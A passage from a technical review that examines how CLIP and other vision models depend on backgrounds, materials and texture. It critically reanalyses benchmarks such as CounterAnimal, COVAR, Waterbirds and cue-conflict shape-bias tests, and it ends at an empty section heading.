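The surrogate has the largest drop in the table, as expected, because Wang and colleagues used it to choose the backgrounds. They therefore left out ViT-B/32 and LAION-400M when comparing model sizes and datasets. They concluded that larger encoders and better-filtered data reduce the drop, while more data of the same kind does little. The smallest drop was 6.56 points, for ViT-H/14, a very large encoder trained on filtered data that takes images of 384 × 384 pixels.

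When Wang and colleagues averaged 80 prompt templates instead of using "A photo of" alone, the surrogate's drop shrank from 30.18 to 23.46 points. The drop for the same encoder trained on LAION-2B shrank less, from 24.20 to 20.25 points. They infer that their selection fitted the single template more than it fitted the surrogate's weights.

A smaller drop does not always mean less reliance on background. The DataComp ViT-L/14 scored 89.29% on the easy photographs, compared with 80.90% for the LAION-400M version, and models that make fewer errors tend to lose less accuracy. As with effective robustness, a fair comparison requires models with equal accuracy on the easy photographs.

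### A thousand names or twenty

In the main test, called "1 vs. 1000", each model chooses among all 1,000 ImageNet class names. This would take too much computation for the multimodal language models, so Wang and colleagues also ran a "1 vs. 20" test. For each animal, they used the 20 names whose text vectors in the surrogate were, on average, most similar to its photographs. Random guessing scores 0.1% on the first test and 5% on the second.

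Cutting the list from 1,000 names to 20 hardly changed the drop for CLIP. The drop went from 30.18 to 31.02 points for the surrogate and from 15.10 to 14.26 points for OpenAI's ViT-L/14. The change was small because most of the wrong answers were already among those 20 names.

MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5 received the question "What is the main object in the image?" For each of the names, the program then measured how improbable the answer "A [name]" was according to each model. The 336-pixel ViT-L/14 in the table is the encoder inside LLaVA-1.5, tested here as a zero-shot classifier.

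| Model, choosing among 20 names | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 (Vicuna 7B) | 47.99% | 39.73% | 8.26 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 40.06% | 30.09% | 9.97 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 pixels (OpenAI) | 87.56% | 75.16% | 12.40 |

The paper's main text compares the multimodal models with CLIP scores from the 1,000-name test. The CLIP figures here are from its appendix and come from the same test as the multimodal models' scores.

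Both multimodal models have smaller drops in accuracy than the encoder, but LLaVA-1.5 recognised fewer than half as many of the easy animals as its encoder did. LLaVA-1.5 lost a quarter of its correct answers, while the encoder lost a seventh. On the logit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, the encoder again has the larger drop. Which of the two looks more robust depends on the scale, so these scores don't support a ranking.

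LLaVA-1.5's low accuracy is probably due in part to the scoring. The probability of an answer depends on how common its words are as well as on the picture, and ImageNet uses some uncommon names, such as "ice bear" for the polar bear and "water ouzel" for the dipper. Replacing the question with "Describe this image in detail" lowered accuracy, and asking whether a named animal was in the picture lowered it severely, because the models often answered yes for animals that weren't there.

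### The claim that ImageNet-trained networks are more robust

Networks trained on ImageNet appeared to do better than CLIP. A ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet lost 9.99 points between the easy and hard photographs, while CLIP models with the same encoder lost between 14.42 and 20.94. ConvNeXt-L, a more recent convolutional network trained on ImageNet, lost 7.65. Wang and colleagues describe ImageNet-trained networks as more robust to the spurious features in CounterAnimal, and note that this contrasts with the results on ObjectNet and the other ImageNet variants.

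Some of the advantage comes from accuracy. ImageNet-trained networks learned these 45 classes from labelled photographs, whereas a zero-shot CLIP model has to match pictures to names, some of them unfamiliar. The ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 scored 84.97% on the easy photographs and OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16 only 73.08%. A straight line through the logits of the 15 ImageNet-trained networks in the paper gives their typical accuracy β on the hard photographs for a given accuracy x on the easy ones:

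$$\mathrm{logit}\,\beta(x) = 1.15\,\mathrm{logit}(x) - 0.95$$

The surrogate lies 9.9 points below this line. Most of the other 27 CLIP models also lie below it, but only by about 2 points on average, and a few lie above it. After the surrogate, the CLIP models furthest below the line all share its ViT-B/32 architecture, but an ImageNet-trained ViT-B/32 is within a point of the line. Most of the apparent advantage of ImageNet-trained networks therefore comes from their higher accuracy, and the remaining advantage is largest over the CLIP models most similar to the surrogate.

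The calculation also weakens the case for filtered data. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 lies 1.6 points above the line, while the DFN-2B version lies 3.4 points below it despite having the smaller drop. Wang and colleagues report that the benefits of size and data quality hold for effective robustness too, but the filtered datasets show no consistent advantage when measured against ImageNet-trained networks.

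The best test of the claim is in the paper's appendix, where the team repeated the whole procedure with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 as the surrogate and called the result CounterAnimal-I. For each set, the table gives the drop and ρ, the distance in points from the line fitted to the ImageNet-trained networks. The line for CounterAnimal-I is a separate fit that excludes the ResNet-50.

| Model | Drop, CounterAnimal | Drop, CounterAnimal-I | ρ, CounterAnimal | ρ, CounterAnimal-I |
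|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M | 30.18 | 19.71 | −9.9 | +8.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, DataComp-1B | 16.12 | 16.23 | −1.9 | +6.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 15.10 | 14.12 | −4.3 | +7.1 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 | 15.37 | 27.74 | −1.8 | −5.8 |
| ImageNet ViT-B/16 | 9.99 | 18.42 | +1.1 | 0.0 |

With the ImageNet-trained surrogate, the ranking reverses, and all 28 CLIP models lie above the line, by about 7 points on average. Changing the surrogate moved the comparison by about 9 points, more than the difference either set was supposed to measure.

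As with ImageNet-D, models trained like the surrogate tend to share its mistakes, so the selection favours models trained on other data. Averaging results from the two sets would not ensure a fair comparison, because the two surrogates may bias it by different amounts.

Wang and colleagues interpret CounterAnimal-I as evidence that each kind of training data has its own spurious features. Their stated aim was to find those of CLIP, which justifies using a CLIP model as the surrogate. But the drops in the table only partly support the claim that CounterAnimal isolates spurious features specific to CLIP. Apart from the ViT-B/32 models, CLIP models generally lost about as much on CounterAnimal-I as on CounterAnimal. The drops changed mainly for the ImageNet-trained networks, which lost more on CounterAnimal-I. In the nine classes for which the paper lists the backgrounds in both sets, the easy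 background is nearly always the same, and the sets differ mostly in which of the less typical backgrounds counts as hard.

### Sorting by visible cues

*Spuriosity Rankings* sorts ImageNet's own photographs by the spurious features they show, so it doesn't choose images by model accuracy. For example, it ranks photographs of otters in rippling water high and those of otters on land low.

The features to be judged still come from a network. The researchers used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet to resist adversarial perturbations, because such training makes it easier to see what each part of a network responds to. For every class, they took the five neural features (single units in the layer before the output) that contributed most to the network's choice of that class. People then looked at the images that activated each feature most, with heatmaps of the active regions, and judged whether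 the feature responded to the object or to something else. A feature that responds to flowers is responding to the object for "daisy" but is spurious for "monarch butterfly". Of the 5,000 pairs of class and feature, people judged 630 to be spurious, across 357 classes.

The spuriosity of an image x in class c is the average activation of the class's spurious features, after putting them on a common scale:

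$$\mathrm{spuriosity}(x, c) = \frac{1}{|S(c)|}\sum_{i \in S(c)} \frac{r_i(x) - \mu_{ic}}{\sigma_{ic}}$$

S(c) is the set of spurious features for class c, r_i(x) is the activation of feature i, and μ_ic and σ_ic are its mean and standard deviation over the images in the class. The "spurious gap" is a model's accuracy on the ten validation images in each class with the highest spuriosity, minus its accuracy on the ten with the lowest.

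All 89 models tested scored 10 to 30 points lower on images without the spurious cues. Zero-shot CLIP models did better on these images than the general trend predicted, and adversarially trained networks did worse. The paper's introduction gives the opposite order, with CLIP the most biased and adversarially trained networks the least. This is probably a slip, since CLIP is among the more robust models in both the detailed results and the earlier work that the paper cites.

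These results favour CLIP, but the cues came from an ImageNet-trained network and people's judgement of what it had learned. CLIP may have learned cues from the web that the ranking leaves out. The models that fell below the trend had the same kind of training as the network that supplied the cues, which resembles the pattern in CounterAnimal and CounterAnimal-I. But earlier work had already found that adversarially trained networks perform poorly on natural image changes, so similarity to that network may not explain their results.

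The variance of the gaps was about three times as large between classes as between models. Models also tended to have trouble with the same classes, and the class-by-class gaps of two models had an average correlation of 0.69. The researchers conclude that training data matter more than training method, but nearly all of the 89 models were trained on ImageNet, so the training data varied too little to test this well.

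In 15.7% of the classes the gap was negative, meaning that models did worse when the spurious cue was present. For "car wheel", they were on average 54.2 points less accurate on images that prominently showed the rest of the car. Many of these images contain two objects that each have an ImageNet class, so "car wheel" is only one defensible answer. In the five classes with the most negative gaps, 80% of the high-ranking images contained more than one labelled object, compared with 8% of the low-ranking ones. Differences in accuracy between backgrounds can therefore also reflect ambiguous labels.

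Finally, the researchers retrained only the last layer of five networks on the 100 training images with the lowest spuriosity in each of the 357 classes. This cut the gap by 10 to 20 points and lowered overall accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on 100 random images per class did not close the gap. The layers below had not changed, so they must already have contained much of the information needed to recognise an otter without water.

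### Which parts of the image produced the errors

A lower score on the hard photographs of CounterAnimal shows that CLIP made more mistakes there, but the mistakes need not come from the background. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, examined the errors individually, using a method they call Cluster-based Concept Importance. It works out how much each region of an image contributes to CLIP's answer:

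1. An algorithm sorts the vectors for the image's patches into groups of similar ones, seven in the published examples. One group might cover the animal's body and another the water around it.
2. The method blocks one group at a time, in every layer of the encoder, so that the summary vector can't take up information from those patches.
3. It computes the cosine similarity between the new summary vector and the text vector of a class.
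4. It compares this with the similarity s for the full image. A group whose removal lowers the similarity a great deal was important to the match.

If s_k is the similarity with group k blocked, the importance of that group is

$$w_k = \frac{s - s_k}{\sum_j (s - s_j)}$$

To check the resulting heatmaps, Agarwal and colleagues replaced pixels with noise, starting with those the method rated most important. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell faster than when they used any rival method to choose the pixels, which suggests that the heatmaps mark regions that CLIP's answers depend on.

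For the audit, they computed a heatmap for the class that CLIP ViT-B/16 had predicted and compared it with an automatically generated outline of the animal. They counted the error as background-driven if the regions highlighted in the heatmap lay mainly outside the outline. They also asked GPT-4o whether the predicted and correct classes look alike, as a chimpanzee and a siamang do, and if so, classed the error as fine-grained confusion.

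CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Background-driven errors made up 6.23% on the easy set and 7.26% on the hard set. Fine-grained confusion was the largest category, at 60.4% across all of CounterAnimal. In one example, CLIP mistook a jaguar for a cheetah even though the heatmap covered the animal. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the flamingos' pose differs between the easy and hard groups, which is plausible because the hard photographs show them against the sky.

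These percentages appear to be shares of the errors, because 60.4% is more than the share of photographs that CLIP got wrong. If so, background-driven errors affected about 2.0% of the easy photographs and 3.4% of the hard ones. This increase of 1.4 points is about a tenth of the total gap of 14.5 points. If the percentages are instead shares of all photographs, the increase is 1.0 point, which is also a small part of the gap.

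But the audit detects only misleading backgrounds, and accuracy can also fall when a neutral background replaces a helpful one. Suppose that the features of a polar bear in an unclear photograph favour "brown bear" over "polar bear" by 3 to 2. Snow favours "polar bear" by 20 to 1, and grass favours neither (all invented numbers). On snow, the combined odds are 40 to 3 for "polar bear", and CLIP answers correctly. On grass, they are 3 to 2 for "brown bear", and CLIP answers incorrectly. Because all the evidence for "brown bear" comes from the animal, the audit would count this error as a fine-grained confusion unrelated to the background, even though only the background changed.

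This does happen in some form. Agarwal and colleagues show a water ouzel that CLIP recognised from the surrounding water, and they use it to argue that accuracy on the easy set exaggerates how well CLIP recognises the animals. The example is also a reason not to treat the 6.23% and 7.26% as the background's whole contribution to the gap. They later built COVAR, a set of edited images in which they control the background and other factors separately.

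The top-five scores in the CounterAnimal paper also point to confusion between similar animals. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 had the correct name among its five best guesses for 96.12% of the easy photographs and 93.19% of the hard ones, a drop of 2.93 points, compared with 15.10 points for its single best guess. Smaller models had the correct name in their top five less often on the hard photographs, and the surrogate's top-five accuracy fell by 16.06 points.

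### The gap after removing the background

If the background were the only relevant difference between the groups, the gap should vanish when the background is removed. Rubinstein and colleagues tested this with the method they had used on ImageNet-D, cutting out the animal and showing it enlarged on a plain grey background.

| What the model received | Gap between easy and hard, in points |
|---|---|
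| CLIP ViT-L/14, whole photograph | 15.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, cut-out from an object-centric learning model | 12.7 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, cut-out from a segmentation model | 8.5 |
| AlphaCLIP, whole photograph | 17.0 |
| AlphaCLIP, whole photograph with the animal marked | 15.2 |

More than half of CLIP's gap remained with the better cut-outs. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the background contributes to the gap but may not be its main cause, and that the hard photographs may simply be harder by 8 to 10 points. The procedure used the correct label to choose among the cut-outs, but this barely affected the gap, which was 8.8 points when the program chose automatically. The AlphaCLIP result is less informative because that model still processes the whole picture, with only an indication of which region to focus on.

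The 8.5 points may overstate the part of the gap that is unrelated to background. The gap was smaller with cut-outs from the segmentation model, which generally outlines objects more accurately than the object-centric one, so perfect outlines might reduce it further. An animal among leaves or tall grass is also harder to cut out cleanly than one on snow or open water. Enlarging the animals could have the opposite effect if those in the hard photographs tend to be smaller and gain more from it.

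The background's estimated share of the gap is about two-fifths here and a tenth in the audit. The two estimates use different models and measure different things. Removing the background takes away both the help that a typical background gives and the harm that a misleading one does, whereas the audit counts only the harm. Testing whether accuracy on the easy photographs falls without their backgrounds would check this directly. AlphaCLIP's accuracy on these photographs rose from 79.0% to 84.4% when the animal was marked, but the background was still visible and the correct label had guided the choice of mark.

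Masking out the background cannot correct for differences in the animals themselves. A flamingo photographed in flight still has its neck and wings outstretched, and an arctic fox photographed in a summer meadow is still brown. To measure the effect of background alone, researchers need pictures of the same animal, in the same pose and coat, against both backgrounds. In practice, this means editing photographs instead of sorting them.

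## Tests that change one factor of an object or scene

A paired test shows a model two pictures of the same object that differ in only one respect, such as the background, so any drop in accuracy must come from that factor. This avoids the main weaknesses of ImageNet-D, which needs a surrogate model, and CounterAnimal, whose two groups contain different individual animals.

Suppose a test has n pairs. In b of them the model is right on the original picture and wrong on the changed one, and in c of them it is the other way round. The accuracy drop and its standard error are

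$$\text{drop} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

With 1,000 pairs, b = 150 and c = 50, the drop is 10 points and its standard error is 1.4 points. If a model scored 80% and 70% on two unrelated sets of 1,000 photographs, the drop would be the same but the standard error would be 1.9 points, because some of the difference could come from which objects were in each set.

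The inference holds only if the edit changes nothing except the chosen factor. Three things commonly go wrong:

- The edit leaves traces. A pasted object has sharp edges and no shadow, and a model may react to these instead of the new background.
- The edit changes the object. An image generator told to put a slug on snow may redraw the slug, and a new material may cover the numerals of a clock.
- The scene becomes physically impossible. A locomotive in a living room is likely to have the wrong size and lighting as well as the wrong surroundings.

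Researchers usually address the first problem with a control image that is edited in the same way but without the change being tested, like the pasted originals in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*.

### Objects pasted onto new backgrounds

Xiao and colleagues built such a control into ImageNet-9, which they introduced in *Noise or Signal* (2020), before CLIP existed. They sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and fish, cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. In the "Mixed-Same" pictures, the new background comes from a photograph of the same class. In the "Mixed-Rand" pictures, it comes from a photograph of a random class. The background gap is the difference in accuracy:

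$$\text{BG-Gap} = \mathrm{acc}(\text{Mixed-Same}) - \mathrm{acc}(\text{Mixed-Rand})$$

Both sets contain pasted objects, so most of the damage from pasting cancels out. The gap measures the benefit of a typical background over a random one, not how well a model would do with no background.

Xiao and colleagues also searched for backgrounds that would make a classifier fail. *Evaluating the Robustness of Vision Foundation Models on an ImageNet Class-Subset*, a master's thesis at the University of Bamberg (Leinberger, 2026), reports that this caused standard models to misclassify up to 87.5% of the images. That figure depends heavily on how many backgrounds the search can try, so the background gap is a better guide to ordinary performance. For example, if a classifier has a 10% chance of failing on each background, independently of the others, it will fail on at least one of 20 backgrounds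 for 88% of objects.

Accuracy on ImageNet-9 without that subtraction is a poor measure of how background affects a model. Leinberger ranked models by accuracy on many test sets, and their order on ImageNet-9 agreed only moderately with their order on his own two sets of rendered objects (rank correlations of 0.51 and 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement). Their order on ObjectNet agreed more closely with those two sets (0.83 and 0.94).

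### CLIP on Waterbirds

Waterbirds, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses the same cut-and-paste technique. The model has to decide whether a bird pasted onto a land or water background is a waterbird, such as a gull, or a landbird, such as a sparrow. The test split has 5,794 pictures. Each bird appears on only one background, so the test is not strictly paired, but half the birds of each kind are on water and half on land.

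*Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* gives these results for OpenAI's CLIP:

| | On water | On land | Drop on the unusual background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.3% | 70.1% | 18.2 points |
| Landbirds | 90.5% | 99.1% | 8.6 points |

There are 642 waterbirds on each background, so the standard error of the drop in their accuracy is about 2.2 points, and chance cannot explain the drop. The drop in points is larger for waterbirds, but the change in odds is larger for landbirds if every wrong answer was the other kind of bird. Under that assumption, a water background multiplied the odds of the answer "waterbird" by about 3 for waterbirds and about 12 for landbirds. Accuracy on landbirds fell by fewer points because CLIP was almost never wrong about them on land.

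The scoring was also unusual. The program compared the vector at each position in the image with the text vectors for waterbirds, landbirds and "background", discarded the positions that best matched "background", and based its answer on the rest instead of using CLIP's summary vector. The researchers devised this method for CLIPpy, their modified CLIP, whose training makes these vectors more informative than CLIP's. The results also varied substantially with the prompts, so the 18.2 points are not a reliable estimate of how much CLIP would lose in normal use.

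The same paper contains a better-controlled comparison between two models trained on the same 12 million image-text pairs. When the background was unusual, a standard CLIP model's accuracy fell from 80.2% to 48.1% on waterbirds and from 71.7% to 38.8% on landbirds. CLIPpy lost 2.0 and 4.1 points, respectively. Since the training pairs were the same, the difference must come either from CLIPpy's other changes, which include pre-trained encoders and a different way of combining the vectors, or from the scoring method, which suits CLIPpy.

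### Generated backgrounds in COVAR

Waterbirds covers one kind of object and two kinds of scene. COVAR, the set that Agarwal and colleagues built after their audit of CounterAnimal, has many more of both. They made its background pictures as follows:

1. They chose 33 ImageNet classes, including zebra, slug, dishwasher and submarine, and took 50 photographs of each.
2. They had GPT-4o propose 20 settings, such as a snowy landscape, a living room, a railway track and a crowded marketplace.
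3. They had Emu2, an image-editing model, place every object in every setting, with an instruction to edit only the background. This gave 33,000 pictures.

CLIP ViT-B/16, choosing among all 1,000 ImageNet class names, was on average 23.78 points less accurate on these pictures than on the original photographs. Accuracy fell little or not at all for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, but by more than 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels. In the CounterAnimal audit, CLIP had recognised the water ouzel, a bird, from the surrounding water, so the large drop for this class is unsurprising.

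The pattern also varies between models. The smaller ViT-B/32 lost about 80% on barn spiders, compared with about 20% for ViT-B/16. Both models lost little on zebras and African elephants.

Some of the 23.78 points may have causes other than reliance on background. Agarwal and colleagues state that their instruction to Emu2 ensured that only background pixels changed, but an instruction can't guarantee this, and they mention no human check of the results. A small animal such as a slug is easy to redraw wrongly. Agarwal and colleagues could have measured the effect of editing alone by having Emu2 redraw each photograph with its original setting, but they report no such control. Some pictures also have more than one defensible label, because ImageNet has a class called "seashore" and one of the 20 settings is a beach.

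Some of the 20 settings suit the object, such as a railway track for a locomotive or the ocean for a shark. A test that used only unlikely settings would probably show a larger drop.

Agarwal and colleagues also applied their audit method, which uses heatmaps to find errors based mainly on the background. These made up 15.6% of ViT-B/16's errors on the new backgrounds, compared with 9.1% on ImageNet. The model was wrong on 47.8% of the edited pictures, so background-driven errors occurred on about 7.5% of them. It was wrong on about 24% of the originals, so the equivalent figure is about 2.2% if the ImageNet share applies to these 33 classes. The increase of about 5 percentage points accounts for a little over a fifth of the total drop in accuracy. The rest could come from the loss of a helpful background, which the heatmaps do not measure, or from damage to the objects.

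When Agarwal and colleagues grouped CLIP's answers by setting, they found that railway tracks strongly biased it towards "locomotive" and "bullet train", even for unrelated objects. Damage to the objects does not easily explain this pattern. CLIP also recognised a barn spider on one background but called it a crab when the background was a beach, and the heatmap showed that it had relied on the beach.

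### Scale, viewpoint and other changes

COVAR also contains 11 variants of each of the 33,000 pictures, which brings the total to 396,000. Four variants change the scale, two change the viewpoint, and two flip the picture, one horizontally and one vertically. The other three are a rotation, a crop and a translation, which shifts the object within the frame. The table gives the accuracy in per cent of three of the 18 CLIP-type models and the unweighted mean of all 18. The second model is the encoder inside LLaVA-1.5, and the third has the highest average in the test.

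| Pictures | OpenAI ViT-B/16 | OpenAI ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | DFN-5B ViT-H/14, 378 pixels | Mean of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New background only | 52.2 | 57.6 | 65.2 | 59.0 |
| Also cropped | 54.8 | 58.4 | 65.7 | 59.9 |
| Also flipped horizontally | 52.3 | 57.8 | 65.4 | 58.5 |
| Also shifted | 51.7 | 57.2 | 65.5 | 58.4 |
| Also rotated | 42.6 | 53.1 | 61.7 | 51.3 |
| Also flipped vertically | 35.2 | 49.5 | 55.0 | 43.2 |
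| Also at another scale | 25.0 | 31.8 | 39.3 | 31.1 |
| Also from another viewpoint | 26.1 | 27.3 | 36.7 | 29.7 |

Changes of viewpoint and scale lowered scores by far the most, by nearly 30 points each on top of the loss from the new background. Agarwal and colleagues call scale the most challenging change, but 12 of the 18 models scored lower on viewpoint than on scale.

These two factors also required the most generated content. For a new viewpoint, a model called Zero123+ received one picture and drew the object from other angles, including sides that the picture did not show. If it drew the back of a dishwasher badly, CLIP's failure to recognize the dishwasher is weak evidence of a flaw in CLIP. A vertical flip only rearranges existing pixels, so the average drop of nearly 16 points it causes is much more reliable evidence that CLIP-type models struggle with unfamiliar orientations.

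To change the scale, Agarwal and colleagues kept the object in the centre and used Stable Diffusion to paint more surroundings around it, enlarging the scene by up to a factor of 8. If this factor applies to each side of the picture, an object that originally filled a 224-pixel frame ends up 28 pixels wide, which is less than two of ViT-B/16's 16-pixel patches. Part of the drop therefore reflects lost detail and would occur on any background.

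The audit suggests that background becomes more important as the object shrinks. For OpenAI's ViT-B/16, the share of errors driven by the background rose from 15.6% to 33.9% with the changes of scale. As a proportion of all pictures, such errors rose from about 7.5% to 25%, which would account for two-thirds of the additional drop in accuracy. In one example, CLIP recognised an African elephant on a railway track, but called it a freight car when the elephant was smaller. Changes of viewpoint barely affected the share of errors driven by the background. But the method may exaggerate the effect of scale, because its heatmap has only 14 × 14 cells. When the object covers two or three of them, most of the highlighted area will often lie outside the object.

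Agarwal and colleagues conclude that carefully filtered training data reduce reliance on background, but their results support this only weakly. The ViT-L/14 encoder at 224 pixels made background-driven errors on about 5.9% of the pictures when trained on DataComp-1B, a filtered collection, and 7.4% when trained on OpenAI's data. For ViT-B/32, the error rate was higher with DataComp-1B, at about 10.4%, than with OpenAI's data, at 7.3%.

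### Rendered objects in different materials

There is much less evidence on material than on background. ImageNet-D's material images all passed a filter based on CLIP's errors, so they can't show how often a change of material causes a mistake. Stylized-ImageNet changes the texture of the whole picture, including the background. The two studies described below avoid both problems, but one used about 160 rendered objects and the other 20 physical ones, and neither tested CLIP as a zero-shot classifier.

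Rendering software can change an object's surface without changing its shape, its pose or the camera angle. In 2023, Bordes and colleagues used Unreal Engine, a video game engine, to produce a family of test sets named PUG. According to Leinberger, the version for ImageNet classifiers covers 151 classes and varies factors such as camera angle, lighting and object size.

For his thesis, Leinberger used a similar method and added explicit changes of material. He took three 3D models from each of 55 categories in ShapeNet, a library of 3D objects, and rendered each one against a standard scene. He then changed one factor at a time: viewpoint, material, background, lighting colour or fog. There are 160 images for each setting of each factor.

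The CLIP model in his comparison had been trained further on labelled ImageNet photographs. He classified each rendered image by a vote among the ImageNet photographs with the most similar vectors, rather than by comparing the image with class names. He used the same kind of test for DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text or labels, but used ResNet-50's ordinary classifier. The table shows their accuracies in per cent for the front view.

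| Material | CLIP ViT-L, fine-tuned | DINOv2-L | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original surface | 41.9 | 43.8 | 18.8 |
| Wood | 28.8 | 41.9 | 6.3 |
| Titanium | 26.3 | 27.5 | 9.4 |
| Camouflage | 21.3 | 34.4 | 3.1 |
| Glass | 20.0 | 22.5 | 3.1 |
| Random noise pattern | 18.1 | 32.5 | 4.4 |

CLIP lost between 13 and 24 points. Even the smallest loss, with wood, means that it recognised 21 fewer objects out of 160, which is unlikely to be chance. The thesis gives CLIP's largest loss as 21.9 points, for glass, but its table lists a loss of 23.8 points for noise. When answers were scored by broad category, so that any kind of chair counted as a chair, CLIP still fell from 55.0% to 37.6% with wood and to 24.8% with noise.

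CLIP was more robust than ResNet-50 in relative terms. When the objects were wooden, CLIP kept about two-thirds of its correct answers, while ResNet-50 kept one-third and DINOv2 kept nearly all of its own. DINOv2 takes images of 518 × 518 pixels and CLIP takes 224 × 224, so training may not fully explain the difference between them.

Changing only an object's material is difficult, even with a renderer. If a clock's face or a laptop's keys are part of the original surface texture, covering the whole object with wood removes details that people would use to recognise it. Glass lets the background show through, and camouflage is designed to hide outlines. Even with their original surfaces, the rendered objects were difficult for the same CLIP model, which scored only 41.9% on them compared with 87.5% on ImageNet.

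Leinberger rendered a second set in which the objects are made of plain plastic in nine colours. CLIP scored between 30.4% and 33.5% depending on the colour, compared with 48.8% on the original surfaces. Leinberger attributes the loss of about 17 points to the missing texture, but it could also be mostly an effect of viewpoint. The plastic scores are averages over five viewpoints, including one from directly above, while the score for the original surfaces may come from an easier selection of viewpoints. DINOv2 lost only about 2 points when both scores were averaged over the same five viewpoints, with 32.6% on the original surfaces in the first set and an average of 30.7% on plastic. The thesis gives no such breakdown for CLIP.

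The small samples also affect the comparison between factors. Leinberger ranks them by the difference in accuracy between the easiest and hardest settings. For DINOv2, this was 25.6 points for viewpoint, 21.3 for material, 7.5 for background, 4.4 for lighting colour and 1.9 for fog. If six groups of 160 unrelated images all had a true accuracy of 42%, the best and worst would differ by about 10 points on average. His groups show the same objects, which reduces the noise by an unknown amount. Even so, the 7.5 points for background could still be mostly chance. The viewpoint result is secure. It supports the ranking in COVAR because a renderer doesn't have to guess what an object's hidden sides look like. For ResNet-50, background mattered almost as much as material, at 14.4 points compared with 15.6.

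### Real tools and 3D-printed plastic

Filming physical objects removes doubts about whether the pictures are realistic. *Fake or Real, Can Robots Tell?* (Tavella, Mearns and Cangelosi, 2025) compared how models describe ten real tools and ten 3D-printed plastic objects. A camera on a robot arm filmed the objects from a ring of positions above a table, and a segmentation model cut each object out of its surroundings. Six models then described the cut-outs: BLIP-2, Gemma 3, a 34-billion-parameter LLaVA model, Llama 3.2 Vision, Qwen2.5-VL and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The prompt asked for the object's name and main visual features, and the program cut off each answer after 15 tokens (words or parts of words).

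The study used six standard measures of text similarity to compare each answer with a description written by a person. It did not count how often a model named the object correctly. All six measures gave higher average scores for the real tools. The researchers also tried a seventh measure, in which CLIP compares the answer with the picture, but discarded it as uninformative because the score was about 0.3 for both sets and every model.

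They conclude that the models have trouble with familiar objects in unfamiliar materials, but the real and printed sets mostly contain different objects. The real set has pliers, tweezers and a digital multimeter, while most of the printed objects are nuts and bolts. A wing bolt may be harder to name than a pair of pliers, whatever it is made of. Many of the printed objects are also bright green and have less detail than real ones.

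The text measures introduce another bias. The human description of the printed pan is "plastic black cast iron pan". BLIP-2 answered "a black frying pan with a handle on it", which names the object correctly but loses marks for omitting "plastic" and "cast iron". For the printed hammer, it answered "a green plastic tool with a handle on it", which gains marks for "green" and "plastic" without naming the hammer.

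Only the adjustable wrench, the hammer and the screwdriver appear in both the real and the printed sets. BLIP-2 named all three real ones. It nearly named the printed wrench, calling it a "wrenet", but it called the printed hammer a tool and the printed screwdriver "a green hat". These three pairs are the closest the study comes to a paired test of material, but the real and printed versions also differ in colour and detail.

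## Tests that set texture against shape

A cue-conflict image gives an object of one class the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. A model that answers "cat" has followed the shape, and one that answers "elephant" has followed the texture. A green plastic hammer does not create this conflict, because its surface is unusual for a hammer but does not belong to any other kind of object.

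### How the images are made

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made the set that most later studies use:

1. They chose 16 broad categories, such as cat, elephant, bottle and truck, and collected 160 pictures of single objects on white backgrounds.
2. They collected 48 pictures of textures, three per category. For animals these are mostly close-ups of skin or fur. For man-made objects they often show many copies of the object side by side, such as rows of bottles.
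3. They replaced any picture that one of four ImageNet-trained networks got wrong, so that each cue was recognisable by itself.
4. They combined objects and textures by style transfer, making five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category. This gave 1,280 images.
5. They left 80 images out of the analysis because shape and texture came from the same category, so 1,200 remained.

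Style transfer relies on a trained network's responses to an image. Let F_i(p) be the response of feature i at position p. The program adjusts the pixels of a new image until its responses resemble the cat's position by position, while a second set of numbers resembles that of the elephant skin:

$$G_{ij} = \sum_p F_i(p)\,F_j(p)$$

The sum runs over all positions, so G records which features occur together but not where. That is a reasonable definition of texture, though it comes from a network rather than human perception.

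### Cue accuracy and shape bias

Suppose a model answers N images, giving the shape category N_s times and the texture category N_t times. The two measures are

$$\text{cue accuracy} = \frac{N_s + N_t}{N}, \qquad \text{shape bias} = \frac{N_s}{N_s + N_t}$$

The table applies them to three invented models with 100 answers each.

| Model | Shape | Texture | Neither | Cue accuracy | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
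| A | 45 | 30 | 25 | 75% | 60% |
| B | 40 | 10 | 50 | 50% | 80% |
| C | 6 | 4 | 90 | 10% | 60% |

Model B has a higher shape bias than model A, even though it recognises fewer shapes, because it gives far fewer texture answers. Model C has the same shape bias as A but recognises almost nothing. A program that guessed at random would have a shape bias of about 50%. Shape bias should therefore be reported together with cue accuracy.

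Figures from different papers are not always comparable. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) uses the same formula but usually reports the median across categories instead of one ratio for all images.

### People and ImageNet-trained networks

Ten people who saw the images briefly, with neutral instructions, had a shape bias of 95.9%. The shape bias was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. For the image of a cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50 gave the label "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%.

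To test whether the network's architecture caused the preference for texture, Geirhos and colleagues built Stylized-ImageNet, in which every ImageNet photograph is redrawn in the style of a randomly chosen painting. Texture in these images therefore gives almost no information about the class. A ResNet-50 trained on them had a shape bias of 81%, so the preference for texture came from the training data, not the architecture.

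### Multimodal language models

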